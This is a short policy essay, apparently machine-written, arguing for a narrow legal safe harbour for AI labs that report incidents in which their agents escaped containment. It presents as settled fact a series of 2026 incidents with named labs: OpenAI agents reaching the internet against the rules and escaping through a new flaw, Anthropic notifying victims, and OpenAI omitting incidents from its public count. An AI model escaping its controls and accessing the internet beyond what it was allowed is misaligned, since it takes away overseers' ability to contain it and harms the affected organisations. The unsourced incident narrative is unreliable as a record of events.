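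The incidents of 2026 don't settle whether labs need a safe harbour before they will disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all disclosed incidents without one. But Hugging Face had already called in the FBI, and a student had publicly warned about AISI's agent, so those two cases might have come out anyway. Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence that labs will speak without protection, because the organisations it contacted in July had noticed nothing. OpenAI, however, left some incidents out of its public count, which suggests that voluntary disclosure has limits.

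A narrow safe harbour would keep most of the benefit. It could bar regulators from fining a lab over an escape it reported promptly, and stop anyone from using the wording of the first notice as proof of fault. Most US states already have laws of this kind for doctors who apologise to patients. The lab's logs could still be used as evidence, and the victim could still claim the cost of cleaning up.

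A lab should get the protection only if it calls the affected organisation first. If it reports to a regulator on day 15 but doesn't tell the victim until day 40, it has protected only itself. The lab should also have to hand over the traces its agent left, stop the runs and preserve its records.

The condition that excludes careless labs is the hardest to write. If the rule excluded only labs that let agents escape twice through the same flaw, OpenAI would probably have kept its protection in July, because its agents used a new flaw. If it excluded any lab that already knew its agents were reaching the internet against the rules, OpenAI would have lost its protection, because an internal team had noticed them doing so in May. The second version is better at catching negligence, but it gives staff a reason not to write down what they notice. A lab should therefore be able to keep its protection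 if it also reports the early signs and pauses the tests until it has dealt with them.
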